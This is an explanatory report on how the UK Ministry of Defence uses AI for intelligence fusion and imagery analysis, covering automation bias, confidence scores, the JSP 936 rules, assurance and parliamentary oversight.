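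Fusion means combining data from several sources into one account of what is where and what it is doing. The software first puts everything into a common form, with a place, a time and a measure of how uncertain each is. It then has to decide which records refer to the same thing. Suppose a satellite picture shows a large aircraft at the north end of a base at nine o'clock, and an hour later a listening post picks up a bomber's radar somewhere within two kilometres. These could be the same aircraft or two different ones. The Ministry of Defence's Playbook describes this difficulty in a case about military planning. A mistake in the count affects every later step that relies on it.

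The next step is to weigh the evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the bombers have arrived, then receives a report that is four times as likely if they have arrived as if they have not. The chance rises to 80%. A second, equally good report from an independent source raises it to 94%, but if the second source had simply read the first report, the chance would still be 80%. Analysts know the danger of counting the same information twice. Software that reads thousands of reports a day will make this mistake constantly unless each report includes a record of where its information came from, and reports often disguise secret sources so that readers can't tell.

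The June letter also mentions "predictive analysis" as a use for the fused data. Predictions are harder to check than a count of aircraft. If a predicted event does not happen, the prediction may have been wrong, or the other side may have changed its plans.

Fusion overlaps with what DI's all-source analysts do. The taskforce lists DI's parent, Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, among its related organisations, but not DI itself. The first users could equally be analysts at Wyton or intelligence staff in a headquarters abroad.

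### The case for speed, and the doubts

Knighton argues for haste on the grounds that war is a competition and the side that adopts technology faster will win. His best example comes from intelligence. Ukraine moved and hid its air defences in the days before Russia invaded in 2022. He said Russia might have found and destroyed them with a tool like the one the United States had used in its campaign in Iran. Nobody can test that, and fast software would have helped only if Russia's sensors had seen the air defences in their new places. Still, the example illustrates well how intelligence can lose its value within days. Knighton concluded that defence should accept more risk where the opportunity is greater.

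People who sell to the ministry, or invest in companies that do, doubted it could move so fast. Craig Beddis, who runs the defence simulation company Hadean, told Coulter (2026), in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*, that contracts took months or years to negotiate and that start-ups could not survive on free trials. Andy Bloxham of the investment firm Foresight Group called the taskforce a credible attempt, but said it was being added to a system "never designed for that pace". Both men would gain from quicker contracts, but Hockenhull, who would not, had made a similar complaint about annual contracts in 2021.

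The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls. For intelligence fusion, though, connecting the software to the data may be harder than buying it. The data sits in old classified systems, and the Playbook's warning about connecting AI to hundreds of IT systems applies however quickly the contract is signed. Knighton said that legacy systems made fusion hard.

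Keir Starmer, who launched the taskforce as Prime Minister, and John Healey, who helped found it as Defence Secretary, had both left those posts by September 2026. Healey has since become Chancellor, which makes him responsible for public spending.

The only early result Knighton described was in another field, where the taskforce had sped up the delivery of AI models for detecting things underwater. On fusion, he said only that it was "making good progress". The latest government announcement about the taskforce's work, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), came out on 2 December. It describes software that lets defence swap one AI model for another, and the users it mentions are the Royal Navy, its commandos and an airborne brigade.

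## How are human judgement and reliability meant to be protected?

Ministry of Defence policy allows software to pick out images for an analyst, but a person must judge what they show. The ministry wrote that the analyst using its satellite imagery tool "remains responsible for interpreting what is seen". This makes clear that the analyst must answer for a wrong report. It may also make wrong reports less common, depending on how well analysts can check the software's work and whether they do so.

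### What an analyst can check

An analyst can delete a wrong mark on a flagged image, but if the software misses a bomber and leaves the image unflagged, the analyst might never open it. Making the analyst responsible for interpretation does not help find these missed bombers unless someone is also assigned to check a sample of the unflagged images.

Analysts may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They may accept a wrong flag, or stop searching the rest of an image because the software has marked nothing there.

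A more accurate tool can lead analysts to check its output less. Suppose a summarising tool makes a serious mistake in one summary out of 50. An analyst who checks every summary against the original reports will find nothing wrong 49 times out of 50 and will be tempted to skim, so the bad summary may get through. A detector with many false alarms creates the opposite danger, because analysts get used to deleting its marks and may delete a real target.

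*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, described how AI could strengthen people's existing biases. An early AI report of an imminent attack might stick in decision makers' minds even after human analysts had judged the risk to be lower. A model trained on old military assessments might repeat them instead of responding to new facts. Both examples are illustrations, and the researchers did not measure how often either happens. They also warned that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the software had saved.

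One official said in an interview that they wanted "meaningful bumps in the road", so that people would stop and question the software's output. For example, analysts could write down their own view before seeing it. This would slow them down, so it makes most sense for the judgements with the most serious consequences.

Developers can also build software that helps analysts reason instead of giving them an answer. Seeing two explanations side by side gives an analyst more reason to think than seeing a single conclusion. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) examines AI methods for analysts who have to weigh competing explanations of conflicting information. The Ministry of Defence and the US Army's research laboratory funded the work.

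### Why a confidence score is not a probability judgement

A detector's score of 0.8 can mislead even if developers have checked it against real results. Suppose half the tiles in their test contain a bomber, and 80% of the tiles scoring 0.8 do. An analyst then uses the detector on a region where only one tile in 100 contains a bomber. A score of 0.8 is still four times as common among tiles with a bomber as among tiles without one, but there are now 99 empty tiles for every tile with a bomber. The chance that a tile scoring 0.8 contains a bomber is therefore 4 in 103, or about 4%.

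Developers often have a good reason to use data in which the target is unusually common. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, contains the Ministry of Defence's main rules on AI. It advises that a model may need extra examples of rare types of object to learn to recognise them. The extra examples can improve detection, but they also make the model's scores too high until somebody corrects them for how rare the object is.

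Even a corrected score indicates only whether something in one picture looks like a bomber, so a convincing decoy should score highly. The analyst has to judge whether the aircraft are real and why they have come, using intercepts, agents' reports and knowledge of how that air force behaves.

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets the standards for all-source work and the wording for such judgements. The Probability Yardstick is a scale of phrases from "remote chance" to "almost certain", each with its own range of percentages. Analysts rate their confidence in the assessment separately. They might call a military exercise "likely" based on one agent's report or on five good sources, but they would be much more confident with the five sources.

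Hughes and colleagues proposed adding technical measures to this system. Analysts would receive details such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data. They would reduce these to two measures, accuracy and past consistency, and then to one rating of "statistical confidence" to help them word the assessment.

A single rating is convenient for ministers, but it hides which type of error a detector makes. Suppose one detector never raises a false alarm but misses a third of the bombers, while another finds every bomber but raises many false alarms. Both might get the same rating, yet the first is better for confirming that bombers have arrived and the second for ruling it out. Analysts therefore need to keep the two error rates separate until they know which claim they are making.

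### Research on British intelligence assessment

The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) has produced two studies on the subject. For one of them, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), its researchers consulted people involved in national security and found that machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise large amounts of data, but that much depended on the analyst's expertise. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* adds that those who introduce the technology need to understand how analysts really work.

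The 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues examined how analysts should present AI-based findings to senior decision makers. GCHQ commissioned it jointly with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the Cabinet Office body that supports the Joint Intelligence Committee. Between June 2023 and January 2024 the researchers interviewed 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, individually or in groups. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using invented results from a plausible machine learning system.

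The officials questioned the AI-based findings much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. They thought its results justified further investigation, but not high-stakes action without support from other sources. Their technical knowledge varied widely, and those who knew more led the discussion. One participant knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

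The officials' caution is weak evidence against automation bias, because they knew that researchers were watching and the exercise drew their attention to the AI. An analyst reading a fiftieth summary late at night is in a very different position. The caution may also not last, because Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less reassurance as AI became familiar.

The researchers argued that avoiding AI also carries a risk. Analysts are supposed to cover the available evidence comprehensively, and may fail to do so if they reject a tool that would find what they miss. This is a strong argument for software that widens a search, though a badly tuned tool could narrow it by repeatedly returning the same kinds of material.

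The study covers assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments, and does not name DI. Much of it probably applies to DI's all-source analysts, who make similar judgements. But it excludes operational and tactical decisions, which DI's work often supports. It also excludes deliberate attacks on AI systems, a serious concern for anyone studying a foreign military that wants to deceive them.

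### The ministry's rules

In 2022 the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) introduced five ethical principles, which JSP 936 repeats:

- **Human-centricity:** teams must consider the good and bad effects of a system on people.
- **Responsibility:** they must establish which people answer for it and how those people control it.
- **Understanding:** the relevant people must understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
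- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must act to reduce unintended bias and harm.
- **Reliability:** the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication of November 2024, turns these into duties for everyone in defence. It lists object detection for intelligence and surveillance as an example of software in scope, so the rules apply to detectors that DI uses. The rules are looser for older systems, which "should" comply as far as possible. SPOTTER, the satellite imagery project that existed by 2019, may therefore have more leeway than a new model, though its team must still assess and manage any extra risk.

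A team must assess ethical risks at the start of a project and again whenever a material change alters the risk. It rates the likelihood and impact of harm together, and this rating determines who must approve the system.

| Risk rating | Who approves the system |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A body covering all of defence, such as the investment committee |
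| Moderate or minor | The command or equivalent organisation, which may delegate the decision |

The rating covers residual risk, which is what remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team could therefore rate a detector as a minor risk because an analyst checks every flag, even if automation bias has made that safeguard much weaker than the team assumes. The team could test the analysts' checks by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

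The Ministry of Defence also calls for training that teaches users how much to trust a system, including practice with unusual cases. Teams must monitor the system's performance in use. If AI supports an important or risky decision, a subject expert should make additional checks. Where AI replaces or assists people, the team must also consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable. For imagery, that would mean finding out how many bombers analysts miss without the software.

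Anyone who uses AI to make a document or image covered by the rules must say so in the product. For high-risk products, whoever bears the risk of a decision should be able to find out how the AI was built and tested. Hughes and colleagues would leave trivial uses unlabelled, because too much detail could overload readers or lead them to give a tool too much weight. The stricter rule lets DI find the reports that relied on a model if it later turns out to be faulty. But if the label is only "AI used", readers can't tell whether software counted the bombers or translated a paragraph.

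Common office tools are out of scope if their output carries little risk, although users still have to check it. A chatbot's summary of intelligence reports could easily be risky enough to bring the chatbot back into scope, but this depends on someone recognising the risk.

The ministry described the 2024 rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available when Dstl's partners compiled *Supporting Resources*, a guide to a set of AI ethics cards. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas where the published part was difficult to apply, including whether evidence is adequate and how people work with AI. They concluded that defence needs better methods, guidance and skills to carry out the rules, according to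 PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

### Evidence that a system works

Assurance means gathering evidence and using it to argue how far people can trust a system. The ministry refers its staff to *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a guide in Dstl's "Biscuit Book" series. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence and an argument that connects them. A developer might claim that a detector finds 90% of bombers in the images that reach Wyton. The evidence could be the detector's results on 2,000 test images. The developer would then have to argue that those images are similar enough to Wyton's.

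That argument is likely to be the weakest part for intelligence work, because developers may have to test a model on unclassified images and then install it on a secret system. It also weakens over time. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the American think tank CSIS, warns that a model can pass its tests and fail six months later because the data or the enemy's behaviour has changed. CSIS found that contracts did not yet reflect the duty to monitor models. The SPOTTER contract does pay data scientists to keep models running, which normally includes watching for such failures.

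In the June 2026 letter, defence's leaders said they planned to develop rapid model evaluation with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI for serious risks. Speed is useful because companies replace their models so often that a model may be out of date before a slow evaluation ends. But a general test cannot show how well DI's analysts will work with a model on their own material. Hughes and colleagues had suggested that a central programme check whether models met minimum standards and that each organisation test them on its own problems. The institute could help with the minimum standards, but DI would still need its own tests.

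### The officers who answer for AI

Each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) and provide a yearly statement with auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork*, published in October 2025, summarises these statements. The ministry judged its implementation of responsible AI to be "at a formative stage", but also found that governance matched the level of AI activity. Both can be true if an organisation has few AI systems and few controls. The match will be harder to maintain now that the ministry's leaders want everyone to use AI daily.

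These findings rest on what the organisations reported about themselves. The ministry gave no figures for how many systems failed a test or how many it stopped. In all the statements, the most significant problem was a shortage of suitably qualified people. The shortage matters for reliability because RAISOs set up the process but depend on experts to test and certify systems.

The report lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, including DI's parent, Cyber & Specialist Operations Command. DI has no separate entry, so the command's statement presumably covers DI's use of AI. The ministry has therefore published no finding about DI alone.

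### Critics and overseers

Some critics doubt that the safeguards are strong enough. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) called for guardrails in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*.

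In imagery analysis, outside companies have supplied data scientists and labelled images for SPOTTER. CETaS (2024) warned that bought-in AI for national security can come with opaque supply chains and too little security testing. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires AI from suppliers to inspire the same confidence as AI built in-house, and requires suppliers to prove their competence. But it acknowledged in the RAISO report that suppliers vary in capability and that contract terms need to be more consistent.

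The ministry promises as much transparency as security allows. It has a fair reason to keep a detector's error rates secret, because an enemy could use them to work out what to hide and how. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the analyst's review works.

Thomas reported a freedom of information reply on policy documents. The reply left staff to verify AI output themselves, which is consistent with the ministry's rule for office tools. The weakness of relying on staff checks is that nobody can tell how often they fail unless someone records them.

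The Commons Defence Committee was more worried about slow progress. In its 2025 report on defence AI, the committee found few areas of defence that would not benefit from the technology. It also noted that the ministry had missed several targets in its digital strategy, according to the consultancy Guidehouse, and expected cultural change to take longer than planned. The government's response covers recruitment and training. In the RAISO report, the ministry added that it needs to hire outside experts, train some staff to a high level and teach everyone else the basics.

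The Defence Committee examines the Ministry of Defence as a whole. The Intelligence and Security Committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, covers DI along with MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It can take secret evidence, so it could ask for the error rates of a model that detects aircraft, though the Prime Minister can keep sensitive material out of its published reports. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees intrusive powers such as interception, for which the Chief of Defence Intelligence can seek warrants. The commissioner mainly checks whether officials use those powers lawfully, rather than whether AI models are accurate.

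The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel has reviewed and advised on draft policies and real cases since 2021. Its members are experts from defence, universities, industry and civil society, including some critics. The panel had met ten times by October 2025.
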